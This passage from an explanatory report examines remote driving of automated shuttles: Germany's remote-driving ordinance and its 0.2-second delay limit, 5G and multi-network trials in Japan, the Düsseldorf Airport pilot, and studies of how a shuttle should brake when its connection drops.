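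If the delay is still too long once the vehicle has reached the new speed, the station repeats the calculation from that speed. With a constant delay of 0.25 seconds, 30 km/h becomes 24, then 19, then 15. With a delay of 0.85 seconds, 30 km/h becomes 7, close to the Swiss limit of 6, then 1.7, then 0.4. Read literally, the ordinance therefore allows the sort of driving that worked in the Swiss slalom for only a few metres. A fixed walking-pace limit would have been simpler, and more useful for a shuttle that only has to get past a van.

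The formula also allows a longer delay distance at higher speeds. At the ordinance's limit of 80 km/h, a vehicle covers 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.7 metres at 30 km/h. The rule stops the delay distance from growing when the network gets worse, but it does not set one distance that is safe at every speed.

The 0.2-second limit is not easy to meet. The Luxembourg system's average video delay of 202 milliseconds would have exceeded it before the driver sent any command. *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) records 150 to 200 milliseconds from camera to screen in a trial with a remotely driven train, which would leave a road vehicle at most 50 milliseconds for its commands.

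### The control station and the driver

The control station must stay in one place while somebody is driving from it, and both station and driver must be in Germany. An arrangement like the Gdansk team's, with the driver in Estonia, would therefore be illegal. For cars and light vans, the screens must show a field of view 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high. For buses, the keeper must prove that the view is good enough, and the vehicle needs a system that detects pedestrians and cyclists when it moves off.

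The screens also show the measured delay, the vehicle's path and its stopping distance, which includes the distance it travels during the delay. When the delay grows, the driver can see that the shuttle needs more room to stop. The system must relay sounds from around the vehicle to the driver, who may not switch them off. The pedals and steering wheel must convey the brake pressure and steering resistance that a driver in the vehicle would feel.

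Drivers log in with a personal key and take a breath test for alcohol before work. During the drive, the station monitors whether the driver is present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition. An inattentive driver first gets a warning.

Remote drivers must be at least 21, work for the keeper and have held a licence for the vehicle's class continuously for three years. They need the physical and mental fitness required of drivers who carry passengers. Their training covers the causes of delay, how to compensate for it, and motion sickness from the screens, which the remote train drivers experienced on their first day.

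A person who drives a bus remotely needs a bus licence and training but not a degree, whereas the technical supervisor of a driverless shuttle needs an engineering qualification. The difference makes some sense, because the remote driver does a bus driver's job and counts in law as the driver. The requirements also mean that a transport company could fill remote driving posts from its own staff. But a remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time and must observe the normal driving and rest periods.

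### Proving that the signal is good enough

A state authority has to approve the operating area, as with driverless vehicles. The keeper submits a map showing the mobile coverage and available bandwidth on every section and explains how it measured them. The authority must look closely at tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings. It can arrange test drives at different times of day and in different traffic. It must also check, on the streets in the operating area, that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition.

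Remote driving is worth testing under heavy network traffic, because crowds can disrupt the connection. Europe's Rail found the train's connection adequate on most runs, until a music festival with 17,500 visitors opened next to the test site and made remote driving impossible. Crowds had caused the same problem for the shuttle in Gdansk. The German ordinance disregards defects that appear only in exceptional circumstances. A festival in a field may count as exceptional, but a shuttle at an exhibition centre is there to carry crowds, so they are to be expected.

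The ordinance is more lenient than the rules for driverless vehicles when an area temporarily does not meet the requirements. If the keeper cannot show that operation is still safe, the authority may suspend the approval but does not have to. Bitkom wants similar leniency for driverless vehicles.

### When the connection breaks

Like the rules for driverless vehicles, the ordinance requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if it loses a connection it needs or if someone gains unauthorised access. The ordinance again leaves the timeout to the manufacturer, but the vehicle reacts automatically only if the interruption is critical for remote driving.

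The ordinance does not specify the equipment that determines how well the vehicle chooses its stopping place. It allows the vehicle to use simpler functions for this manoeuvre than those of a highly automated vehicle, so an ordinary minibus with remote controls and limited automation can qualify, which keeps costs down. But a minibus that can only hold its lane and brake will stop in the lane, where traffic behind may hit it. An automated shuttle that is still within its design domain can look for a lay-by.

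A separate emergency braking system must remain available. It must not be functionally identical to the system that brings the vehicle to its minimal risk condition, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. These requirements would have ruled out the arrangement in Gdansk, where the shuttle's safety sensors were off in manual mode. Passengers must also have an emergency stop switch that is protected against accidental use.

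The remote driver may resume only after somebody has identified and removed the cause of the stop. This is easy if a lorry blocked the signal and has since driven off. If the shuttle has stopped in a permanent gap in coverage, the driver cannot remove the cause from the desk, and somebody on site has to drive it out.

### A five-year trial

The ordinance expires at the end of November 2030, and much of it is designed to produce evidence. Every vehicle keeper must have independent researchers evaluate how remote driving affects traffic safety and the remote drivers, and whether the rules are suitable. Interim reports are due every year, and a final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. For a vehicle registered after November 2027, the final report would be due after the ordinance expires.

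The vehicle stores its network data throughout each remote drive. After an accident, a near miss, a lost connection or a lane departure caused by the delay distance, the keeper must immediately send the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt the data from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after it. Over five years, these data could show whether 0.2 seconds is a sensible limit, which neither the Swiss slalom nor a calculation can settle.

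### The shuttle at Düsseldorf Airport

The first German passenger trial relevant to these questions ran from 13 July to 28 August 2026 between Düsseldorf Airport's railway station and its terminals. The partners were the transport company Rheinbahn, the airport, the defence and automotive group Rheinmetall and its subsidiary MIRA, which develops remote driving systems. They had planned to start in May with two vehicles on about 2.5 kilometres of public road, according to heise online's *Pilot project with remote-controlled shuttle buses starts in May in Düsseldorf*. The driver sat at several monitors in a control centre near the station, connected to the vehicle by mobile radio.

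A trained safety operator stayed on board each vehicle and could take over at any time. The free service had five stops. It ran on weekdays from 10 a.m. to noon and from 1 to 3 p.m., with a departure every 30 to 40 minutes (Rheinmetall, *Teleoperated shuttles begin real-world testing*, 2026). Over seven weeks, that is about 140 hours of service, enough to find recurring weak spots in the network but probably too little to measure the rate of rare accidents.

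According to MIRA's *Bringing teleoperation to the real world*, the partners wanted to learn how reliable the system is in daily operation, how passengers and drivers experience it, and what it is worth to a transport company. They had published no results by early December 2026. The most informative figures would be how often the connection failed or its delay exceeded 0.2 seconds, and how often the person on board had to take over. Without these figures, a summer without accidents would mainly show that the safety operators intervened when needed.

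The pilot used two people per vehicle, so it saved no labour. Even without the safety operator, each moving vehicle would need its own driver. MIRA argues, with some justification, that companies could deploy their drivers more flexibly. At an average of 20 km/h, the 2.5 kilometres take less than eight minutes, and the driver could then operate a vehicle elsewhere in the city without travelling there. Rheinmetall also mentions moving vehicles around depots, which looks like an easier way to start than an airport road because speeds are low and there are no passengers to injure.

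### Driving or assisting

The strongest argument for driving automated shuttles remotely is that an operator can get them past harmless objects they have stopped for. The Swiss project tested this with objects such as branches and plastic bags. Both vehicles detected the objects and made an emergency stop, as designed. The operators then took control and either steered around the object or drove over it at less than 1 km/h. Under Germany's rules for driverless vehicles, someone would have had to go out and remove the object.

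Steering around the object is better where there is room. Driving over it presumably means overriding, based on a video picture, the emergency brake that has just stopped the vehicle. At 1 km/h the shuttle moves only 24 centimetres in 850 milliseconds, but it can still crush whatever is inside the bag. An operator who cannot tell what the object is should send someone to look.

The van in the lane is a weaker reason for remote driving, because the operator can usually get the shuttle past it with remote assistance. Driving 30 metres remotely at 6 km/h takes 18 seconds, and the connection has to hold throughout. Remote driving also gives an intruder more control, since the vehicle obeys steering commands without first checking a plan. The Swiss testers tried to take control of the Loxo Alpha in this way. Zumkehr and colleagues report that the system was resilient but do not describe the individual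 attacks.

A shuttle operator therefore has good reason to follow the Swiss order and drive remotely only when assistance has failed, at walking pace and with emergency braking on wherever possible. Driving the whole route remotely, as in Düsseldorf, makes passengers depend on the network for the entire journey and is harder to justify for a shuttle that can drive itself. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which bans remote driving, operators can only assist.

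## Keeping the connection up: 5G trials in Japan

A remote operator who only watches and assists can tolerate some delay but still needs video. Japanese rules require the supervisor's equipment to receive clear video, clear sound and the vehicle's position constantly and immediately, according to 総務省's *レベル４自動運転移動サービスの社会実装促進に向けた通信システムの信頼性確保等に関するモデル集* (2026), the communications ministry's collection of trials. The government wants driverless passenger services in 100 places by fiscal year 2027, so mobile network operators have been testing ways to maintain the video on ordinary streets.

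### Why the upload is the weak point

The shuttle uploads its video, and uploads are slower than downloads partly because many 5G networks alternate between the two directions on one band of frequencies. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) describes European trials in which four of every five time slots carried data to the vehicle and one carried data from it.

NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, calculates the theoretical maximum for a test network with a similar split, in megabits per second:

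- to the device: 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 × 4.8 = 1,228
- from the device: 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 × 5.6 = 89.6

The data rate in each direction is the product of the bandwidth in megahertz, the share of time given to that direction, the share left for users' data, the number of parallel streams and the bits per second that each hertz carries. The time split makes the upload four times slower than the download. The difference in parallel streams slows it by another factor of four, because the base station sends four at once and the device sends only one.

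Remote monitoring needs much less than 89.6 megabits per second. The partners in a tunnel trial in Kamishihoro, Hokkaido, set the requirement at 3.5 megabits per second up and 0.5 down, according to 総務省's *トンネル内のレベル４自動運転実現に向けた電波環境整備の実証*. At that rate, an 89.6-megabit cell could in theory serve 25 shuttles, but they would share it with other users nearby, and few places have a perfect signal. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2024), in *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale*, consider it unclear whether common 5G configurations can support several remotely driven vehicles at once.

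The shuttle's connection is interrupted at each change of radio cell and is also affected by uneven coverage. Mobile operators have concentrated on places where people use their phones, which don't always include the roads. KDDI, one of Japan's large mobile operators, acknowledged this at a ministry meeting in November 2025, recorded in 総務省's *自動運転時代の“次世代のITS通信”研究会（第三期）（第四回）議事録* (2025).

### NTT's forecast and its 99%

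The telecoms group NTT tested a system that spreads the video over several mobile lines and predicts the quality of each a few seconds ahead. The prediction uses the vehicle's position, the time, past measurements and the latest radio conditions (杉山, 2025, *NTTGのモビリティ関連の取り組み*). If one line is predicted to weaken, the system might change the split between two lines from 7:3 to 3:7 before the video degrades. A system that switches only after the quality has dropped loses some video first.

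NTT's target was for 95% of the transmission to have a delay of no more than 400 milliseconds. One line alone met this limit for 92% of the transmission and the other for 53%, while the new system met it for 99%. The Japanese original presents 95% as the target, but the English release, NTT's *Launch of "Communication Stabilization Solution" for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is worded as if 95% had been the result without the technology. The fairest comparison is with the better single line, on which 8% arrived late, compared with 1% on the new system.

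NTT measured the delay while driving on public roads but does not report the route, duration or number of runs. The measurement ended at a cloud server, so it excludes the delay between the server and the operator's screen. The threshold is also uncertain, because a later NTT article says 99% of packets arrived within 500 milliseconds.

The result is also better than expected from simple duplication. If the two lines were late independently, both would be late 0.08 × 0.47 = 3.8% of the time, and a system that always used the faster copy would be on time about 96% of the time. Perhaps the lines were weak in different places, or moving traffic off an overloaded line made that line faster. Either effect could depend heavily on the route, so another town might not reach 99%.

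The percentage also does not show how long each interruption lasted. If it applies to time, 1% of an hour is 36 seconds. That could be 72 interruptions of half a second, which an operator would barely notice, or one outage during which a shuttle at 18 km/h covers 180 metres.

Video that arrives on time can still be too blurred to show a cyclist. A month after the release, NTT's *Establishment of Technology for Automatic Evaluation of Remote Monitoring Video Quality* (2025) announced a model that estimates how well people can recognise objects in remote monitoring video. The model is now part of an international standard. KDDI told the ministry's study group that the industry still had to agree on how clear video must be for each use.

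### A reserved slice in Nagoya

The mobile operator Docomo, its subsidiary NTT Com and the American self-driving company May Mobility tried reserving capacity for a vehicle on the public network with a network slice, a virtual network that the operator sets aside for one kind of traffic. The slice is meant to keep a crowd watching videos nearby from taking the capacity the vehicle needs for its upload. Slicing works only where 5G runs on its own core equipment. On the rest of the route, the base stations gave the vehicle's data priority over ordinary customers' data.

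The test took place in March 2025 on a route between Nagoya Station and Tsurumai Park (NTTドコモ, 2025). A converted Toyota minivan had been making eight trips there each weekday since November, carrying up to four passengers per trip (NTTドコモ, *名古屋市内における自動運転シャトルの紹介*, 2024). The minivan's cameras sent video to a monitoring centre in Tokyo.

NTT Com, Docomo and May Mobility (2025) report in *愛知県名古屋市でネットワークスライシングの実証実験に成功* that the upload held its target speed on about 96% of the route, compared with about 73% on an ordinary line. The text of their release does not give the target speed or the number of runs. The 96% reflects slicing and priority together, so it does not show the effect of slicing alone. It also measures speed, not delay, so it is hard to compare with NTT's 99%.

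The percentage is a share of distance, so an average of 40 metres per kilometre remains below target, down from 270. At 18 km/h, the vehicle would cross those 40 metres in eight seconds, but if it had to stop there at a traffic light, the remote operator could have a poor picture for a minute.

This method suits Nagoya's busy centre because a slice protects against congestion. A slice does not add capacity to the network or strengthen a weak signal, and Docomo told the study group that it would still have to adjust its base stations where the signal was poor. A follow-on trial with three vehicles, still with a safety driver on board, is due to run from September 2026 to March 2027 (NTTドコモ, 2026).

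### Using several operators

The safest way to use two networks is to send every packet over both and keep whichever copy arrives first. This doubles the upload traffic, and upload capacity is already scarce. *Experiment of Integrated Technologies in Robotics, Network, and Computing for Smart Agriculture* (Ishibashi, 2022) describes the same trade-off between availability and efficient use of the network.

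Splitting the packets between networks avoids the waste, but a frame is complete only when its last packet arrives. Fezeu and colleagues point out that one poor network therefore delays the whole frame. They suggest using one operator at a time and switching when its upload speed drops. According to Torii, Tsubaki and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating MP-QUIC with Retransmission Control for Video Streaming*, the usual software for distributing packets is poorly suited to deciding when to switch, because it relies only on measured delay and cannot avoid sudden increases in it.

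A shuttle can handle different kinds of data differently. Stop commands and heartbeats are tiny, so sending them over every network adds almost no traffic. The video can go over whichever network is best at the time.

Such arrangements are still mostly experimental. BOLDLY, a SoftBank subsidiary that runs automated buses, currently gives each vehicle the SIM card that connects best. *BOLDLY事業紹介* (池田, 2025) lists using several carriers among the improvements the company needs. In Seika, near Kyoto, a trial bus used three lines at once to keep its video running.

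### Sending a smaller picture

When the upload slows, the vehicle can reduce the video quality before the picture freezes. NTT, Docomo and Toyota tested this on the Tomei motorway, sending three camera views to a cockpit about 80 kilometres away, though nobody drove the vehicle remotely. NTT told the study group that the ordinary video, which ran at a fixed 4 megabits per second, froze repeatedly. The adjusted video varied between 0.5 and 4 megabits per second and ran more smoothly. At 2 megabits per second or less, the software kept the road ahead and nearby vehicles sharp and compressed everything else.

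This requires the software to identify which parts of the picture are important. On a motorway, the important part is usually the road ahead, but a shuttle's operator may need to see a child at the edge of the picture, which the compression could blur.

In another field test, Okada, Azuma and colleagues adjusted the video using both measured and predicted network quality (*Video Quality Control Method Based on Mobile Network Quality Measurements and Predictions*). The video froze 28% less often than with earlier methods, but the total frozen time fell by only 10%, so the average freeze was about 25% longer (0.90 / 0.72 = 1.25). The method seems to have removed mainly short freezes, which an operator can tolerate most easily.

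### Mapping the route and dealing with known gaps

BOLDLY finds that some weak spots on its routes are there on every trip, while others come and go. A survey before the route is approved will find the permanent ones, and the mobile operator can often improve them. On one automated bus route, KDDI more than doubled the upload speed by adjusting its equipment. But turning an antenna towards a road can weaken the signal in nearby homes.

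A coverage map also goes out of date as buildings go up, trees grow and mobile operators move their masts. At the ministry meeting, BOLDLY's network specialist proposed that automated buses, which can measure signal strength, delay and bandwidth whenever they run, pass the readings to the mobile operators. The company running the shuttles would then also have a current map to show the authority.

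If a gap in coverage remains, the shuttle can slow down before it. This helps in remote driving, because a slow vehicle strays less from its line when commands arrive late. But a shuttle that drives itself then spends longer without a connection. Crossing a 40-metre gap takes 8 seconds at 18 km/h and 24 seconds at 6 km/h, so a timeout is more likely to stop the shuttle inside the gap at the lower speed. If the supervisor must be able to see the shuttle throughout, it should not enter the gap.

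If the connection deteriorates unexpectedly, a vehicle can stop before losing it. NTT has demonstrated unmanned farm machinery that stops safely when it detects that the network is getting worse. A shuttle could use the last seconds of a usable connection to choose a better stopping place and let the supervisor tell the passengers why it is stopping.

### Satellites, private radio and light

A backup link outside the public mobile network can cover places where every mobile operator's signal is weak. Satellite links reach remote mountain roads, but rain, snow, hills and buildings can block them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) gives a typical delay of 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a satellite link could exceed NTT's 400-millisecond benchmark even in normal operation. The trial in Nakanojo, a mountain town, used the satellite link to monitor the vehicle while it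 was stationary. Such a link would be enough to talk to passengers after a stop and to release the shuttle.

A private 5G network has its own frequencies, so phones in a crowd do not compete with the shuttle. Its owner can also give uploads a larger share of the transmission time. But each base station covers only a few hundred metres, and the owner must get a licence and pay for the equipment, so a private network suits an airport or a hospital campus better than a long rural route. In January 2026, a consortium tested a bus with private 5G and communication control in Yokohama, near a zoo that attracts heavy weekend traffic, according to NTTドコモビジネス's *横浜市で、自動運転におけるローカル 5Gと路側インフラを活用した自動運転走行支援および無線リソース最適化による車内遠隔監視の実証を開始* (2026).

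A trial in Matsue, in western Japan, used light as a backup for the mobile network. Transmitters on roadside poles tracked a receiver on the roof of a bus. The link needs a clear line of sight, because anything between the transmitter and the receiver breaks the beam. Its advantage is that it fails for different reasons from a mobile network.

### What a second network is worth

Suppose two networks each fail on 1% of a route. If the failures are independent, both networks fail on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the route. On a 10-kilometre route, a shuttle using both networks would be without a connection for one metre, compared with 100 metres on a single network.

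Now suppose that half of each network's failures have a shared cause. Both networks fail together on

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*²,

where *s* is the 0.5% of the route with a shared failure and *q*, also about 0.5%, is the chance that one network fails separately on the rest. The result is about 0.5%, or 50 metres. The second network has halved the gap instead of making it a hundred times smaller. If a third network shares the same failures, it brings almost no further improvement.

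Separate mobile networks can share infrastructure, so one fault may affect several of them. A power cut can shut down every mast in a district. Operators sometimes put their antennas on the same mast, and SoftBank told the study group that operators install antennas jointly in railway tunnels. Their fibre cables may run through the same duct, where one digger can cut them all. On the Tomei motorway, two of NTT's three lines belonged to Docomo, and NTT reported that all three were sometimes poor at once.

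One operator's failure can also cause another's, because customers of a large network that goes down may move to the remaining ones, leaving less capacity for the shuttle's video. All the paths also end at the same gateway, which reassembles the packets, so if it fails, the connection is lost even when all three radio links work. A company buying a second connection should therefore ask where the masts get their power, what route the fibre takes and whether a second gateway can take over.

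Redundancy makes outages rarer and shorter if the networks fail independently. Suppose each network fails for 10 seconds once every 1,000 seconds, which is again 1% of the time. With independent failures, both are down together about once every 14 hours, and for only 5 seconds on average, because the joint outage begins when the second network fails and ends as soon as either returns. If half the failures affect both networks at once, the shuttle loses its connection for the full 10 seconds about every 33 minutes.

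Even in the better case, each shuttle would lose its connection about once a day, and five seconds is ten times the timeout in the VALU3S requirement. KDDI told the ministry's study group that no connection holds everywhere and at all times, including during disasters and network failures. Docomo asked shuttle companies to agree in advance on what their vehicles should do during outages and planned maintenance. A company can keep its shuttles at the depot during planned maintenance, but in an unannounced outage a shuttle has to reach a safe stop without help from the control centre.

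## When the remote driver's connection drops: two studies of the fallback

If a shuttle loses its connection while a remote driver is steering it, nobody is driving. Many remote driving systems then brake immediately to a standstill, which is probably what a human driver would do after suddenly losing sight of the road. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, by four researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, examines how this braking affects the car behind. Brettin and colleagues build on the result to propose limits on where anyone should operate a vehicle remotely.

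### The car behind

The Braunschweig analysis begins with a remotely driven car on a straight city street and an ordinary car close behind it. The connection fails and the remotely driven car brakes. Drivers can often see why a car ahead might brake, such as a red light or a child near the kerb, but a lost connection isn't visible from outside, so the driver behind can only react to the brake lights.

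To estimate how often the two cars would collide, the researchers used drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They kept only pairs of vehicles in which one had clearly been following the other for at least a second, and left out pairs with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist close by. They started a simulation from each remaining frame, about 186,000 in all. In each one, the car in front braked immediately, and the driver behind braked after a fixed reaction time.

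The researchers modelled that driver in two ways. In the simpler model, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after the reaction time. The other, the intelligent driver model, adjusts the braking to speed and distance and often brakes more gently than it could. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, with the simpler model first.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Car in front brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Car in front brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
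|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 s | 8% / 9% | 1% / 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% / 47% | 6% / 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% / 73% | 19% / 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% / 86% | 37% / 83% |

If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide whenever the gap between them, measured in seconds, is shorter than the reaction time. The simpler model's results for 3.41 m/s² therefore largely reflect how closely people drive. The gap was under two seconds in roughly half of the frames. The same relation explains why harder braking changed little when both cars did it. With a reaction time of one second, 10% of the runs ended in a collision at 6.5 m/s², compared with 9% at 3.41 m/s².

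These percentages are not accident rates. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so one tailgating car can be counted many times. With a reaction time of zero, for example, all 63 runs that ended in a collision came from the same pair of vehicles. The simulation also covers only one stretch of road, and the following cars have no automatic emergency braking, which would make many of the impacts less severe. The researchers claim only that the probability is too high to ignore, and the evidence supports that.

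### Rating the risk

Vehicle engineers rate a hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the situation arises) and by controllability (whether the people involved could still prevent the harm). The researchers rate the severity as at least S1, the lowest class that involves injuries. S1 applies to rear impacts above about 4 to 10 km/h. A heavy lorry hitting the car from behind would do far more damage. Even if the car were empty, people could be hurt if the lorry pushed it onto the pavement or a third vehicle ran into the lorry.

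They do not rate exposure, because the simulation has no data on how often a remotely driven vehicle has somebody close behind it or how often it loses its connection. They argue that close following is an everyday event, and that developers should not assume lost connections are rare unless they have evidence for the area in question.

The researchers think nobody can control the situation, because the remote driver is cut off and the driver behind reacts too late and has too little room. That is too strong as a general claim, because more than 90% of the simulated drivers who reacted within a second stopped in time. But the researchers' reasoning is enough to rule out C0, the most favourable class, which covers situations that practically anyone can handle.

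Apart from the connection, everything on the vehicle is working, and the brakes do what the developers specified. The researchers therefore attribute the flaw to the specification and want developers to address it at the concept stage. They don't prescribe a solution, but they reject two simple options. Lane-keeping and distance-keeping assistants need supervision by a human, who is no longer connected. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only when a collision is imminent, and it does not always prevent one. The vehicle would have to be able to steer and brake without human supervision.

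### Stopping a shuttle from 30 km/h

A shuttle has the additional problem that some of its passengers may be standing. If it brakes steadily at a deceleration *a* from a speed *v*, it stops in the time and distance

*t* = *v*/*a* and *s* = *v*²/(2*a*).

A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 2.4 m/s², Germany's limit for standing passengers, stops in 3.5 seconds over 14.5 metres. At 6 m/s², it stops in 1.4 seconds over 5.8 metres.

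Gentle braking also helps the traffic behind. Suppose a car is following at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.41 m/s². To avoid a collision, the car needs a gap of

*g* = *vt*ᵣ + *v*²/(2*a*꜀) − *v*²/(2*a*ₛ),

where *t*ᵣ is the reaction time, *a*꜀ the car's deceleration and *a*ₛ the shuttle's. The gap is 17 metres if the shuttle brakes at 6 m/s², but only 8 metres if it brakes at 2.4 m/s². At 30 km/h, that is the difference between following two seconds behind and one second behind.

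Hard braking, however, is safer for people and obstacles ahead. With a timeout of half a second, the shuttle covers 4.2 metres before it starts to brake. If somebody is standing ten metres ahead when the connection breaks, a shuttle that brakes at 6 m/s² stops just in time, but one that brakes at 2.4 m/s² hits them at 23 km/h.

When the connection drops, no single braking rate suits all of the passengers, the car behind and a person ahead. A shuttle whose sensors still work can brake gently by default and harder only when something is in the way, so obstacle detection has to stay on while the remote driver is steering.

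A longer timeout also means harder braking for the passengers. To stop within 14.5 metres of the point where the connection broke, a shuttle that waits half a second has to brake at 3.4 m/s², compared with 2.4 m/s² if it braked immediately. *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, by Strauß, Pinke and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to a failed brake. It describes a prototype by the supplier Continental, a heavily rebuilt EasyMile EZ10 that could reach 30 km/h. If the main brake can deliver 3.5 m/s² in normal driving, they want at least 5 m/s² from the backup, because the shuttle gets closer to the obstacle while detecting the fault.

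### A fall at 11 km/h

Passengers fall on ordinary buses and trams too. *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport* cites an estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 falls per million passenger-kilometres. When a bus pulls away, those who fall are typically trying to reach a seat, and many are women or over 65. Falls under braking happen mid-journey and affect both sexes and all age groups about equally, so waiting until older passengers have sat down does not solve the problem.

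Even 2.4 m/s² may be too much for some people. Recent bus studies recommended limits of 1 to 2 m/s², according to *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males*. At 1 m/s², a shuttle would need 35 metres to stop from 30 km/h. In that paper's own tests, volunteers standing without support coped better with an abrupt jolt than with the strongest acceleration or braking. A hard stop may therefore be unsafe even if the braking starts softly.

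Even seated passengers can fall when a shuttle brakes suddenly. On 20 February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly just after leaving a stop, with two passengers and a safety operator on board, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *EasyMile Autonomous Shuttle Operations Paused in U.S. After Minor Incident in Ohio*. It was travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h). Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* records that one passenger slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. The service had opened earlier that month, after 115 safety and operational tests and exercises.

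Insurance Journal (2020) reported that by 25 February the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states. The shuttles could still drive without passengers. In May, NHTSA set conditions for lifting the suspension, with safety measures that included seat belts and better instructions for passengers. The city's project team, Smart Columbus (2020), said further adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not prevent them all. Because seat belts protect only seated passengers, a service that relies on them cannot carry standing passengers.

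A slight deviation in the steering had triggered the stop. The shuttle had not lost its connection, and nobody was driving it remotely. EasyMile called stopping the safest response, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020), and for avoiding collisions it may have been right. Strauß and colleagues calculate that a shuttle whose steering turns by itself could move 1.5 metres sideways in 0.7 seconds, before a safety operator could react. Their prototype made a full stop if it detected such a fault, and stopped more gently if one of its two main batteries failed.

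A lost connection is more like the failed battery. The shuttle is still on its path when the connection drops, and if its steering and sensors are working, it usually has time to slow down without throwing anyone to the floor.

### Where remote driving may take place

Remote drivers often take over where the automated driving system cannot cope, which is also where it is least certain to stop gently. If the connection fails there, for example in roadworks, the vehicle is in what Brettin and colleagues call an undefined state. It might stop safely, hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

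The automated driving system is already on board to serve as the backup, and it may well manage to stop the vehicle if the connection drops. But the developer cannot promise this to an authority, because the vehicle requested a remote operator when this same system could not handle the roadworks.

Brettin and colleagues would therefore confine remote operation to what they call a teleoperation operational design domain. This domain includes the automated driving system's own domain and can extend beyond it, but only as far as an onboard system can still perform an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. The same limit applies to remote assistance.

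In one example, the automated driving system can handle a highway in dry weather. A remote operator may take over in rain, because the vehicle can still reach an acceptable stop by itself, but not in snow, when nothing on board can do this. An authority might therefore allow the service in summer and refuse it in winter, however good the mobile coverage is.

The rule changes what a manufacturer has to prove. Under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in vehicles, components whose failure could injure people receive a grade called an ASIL, which determines how rigorously developers must design and test them. If safety depends on the connection, the connection needs an ASIL, which is hard to assign to a public mobile network. If the vehicle can always stop adequately by itself, the connection needs only ordinary quality management, and the strict requirements apply to on-board equipment,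 which the manufacturer can design and test.

If the connection fails *λ* times per hour and a fraction *p* of the failures leads to a collision, the expected number of collisions per hour is *λp*. In the earlier example, two independent networks fail together about every 14 hours. If one of these failures in 100 leads to a collision, a collision is expected about every 1,400 hours of remote driving. Adding another network can at best reduce *λ*, whereas a better fallback reduces *p* whatever caused the failure.

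The rule works only if the vehicle or the operator detects the boundary. The desk controls still work beyond it, so an operator could drive on without knowing that the fallback is no longer available. The vehicle would therefore have to monitor conditions such as heavy rain and warn the operator early enough to stop.

Brettin and colleagues also leave open what makes a stop adequate. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens to private cars after they have stopped. An operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and taking an unacceptable risk by moving it. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping vehicles out of places where they have no acceptable way to stop, even if the automated driving system can drive there.

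### A shuttle in roadworks

Suppose roadworks narrow a shuttle's route to a single lane for 60 metres. The shuttle stops in front of them, and a remote driver takes over.

Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, tested a similar task with a prototype driverless taxi on a German test track, with passengers on board. An experienced operator took the taxi around mock roadworks seven times with a steering wheel and pedals, and seven times by marking a path for it to follow. With the wheel and pedals, the operator could have driven at up to 36 km/h but rarely exceeded 5 km/h. The average speed was just over 4 km/h with both methods.

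At 5 km/h, a shuttle needs 43 seconds to cover the 60 metres. With the two independent networks, it would lose its connection during about one trip in 1,200. If half of each network's failures had a shared cause, the figure would rise to about one trip in 46, or once every two or three days on a route with 20 trips a day.

The low speed removes most of the conflict over braking, because at 2.4 m/s² the shuttle stops within 40 centimetres. Under the proposed rule, the company still has to consider where the shuttle would end up if the connection failed at any point along the 60 metres. A shuttle stopped in the narrowed lane blocks traffic, which may be acceptable if staff can reach it quickly. If the temporary lane crosses a tram track, the shuttle must be able to clear the rails without the remote driver, because stopping on them is not acceptable. If it cannot, the remote driver should leave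 it in front of the roadworks, and a field operator should drive it through.

The assessment can become outdated within hours. If workers move the barriers, someone has to check the route again, and the daily test drive before service would be a good time to do it. The weather can also change while the shuttle is between the barriers. If rain prevents its sensors from detecting workers, the remote driver should bring it to the nearest acceptable stopping place while the connection still works.

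### Choosing a fallback

The five main options make very different demands on the vehicle.

| Fallback | What must still work on board | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Timer, brakes and their power supply | Junctions, rails, tunnels, traffic close behind |
| Slow stop | The same, plus steering and obstacle detection | When a person or vehicle is too close ahead |
| Pull over | All-round detection, positioning, path planning, steering, brakes | When the kerb or bay is occupied, or roadworks leave no space |
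| Follow a stored path | Stored path, positioning, steering, brakes, obstacle detection | When something enters the path, or the path ends in a bad place |
| Continue to the next stop | The complete automated driving system | Outside the design domain, or when the system itself has a serious fault |

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, so even a vehicle with better options should keep it as a last resort. According to Strauß and colleagues, a shuttle travelling below 15 km/h can brake without applying steering force, but at higher speeds in town it should follow a predefined steering angle while it brakes.

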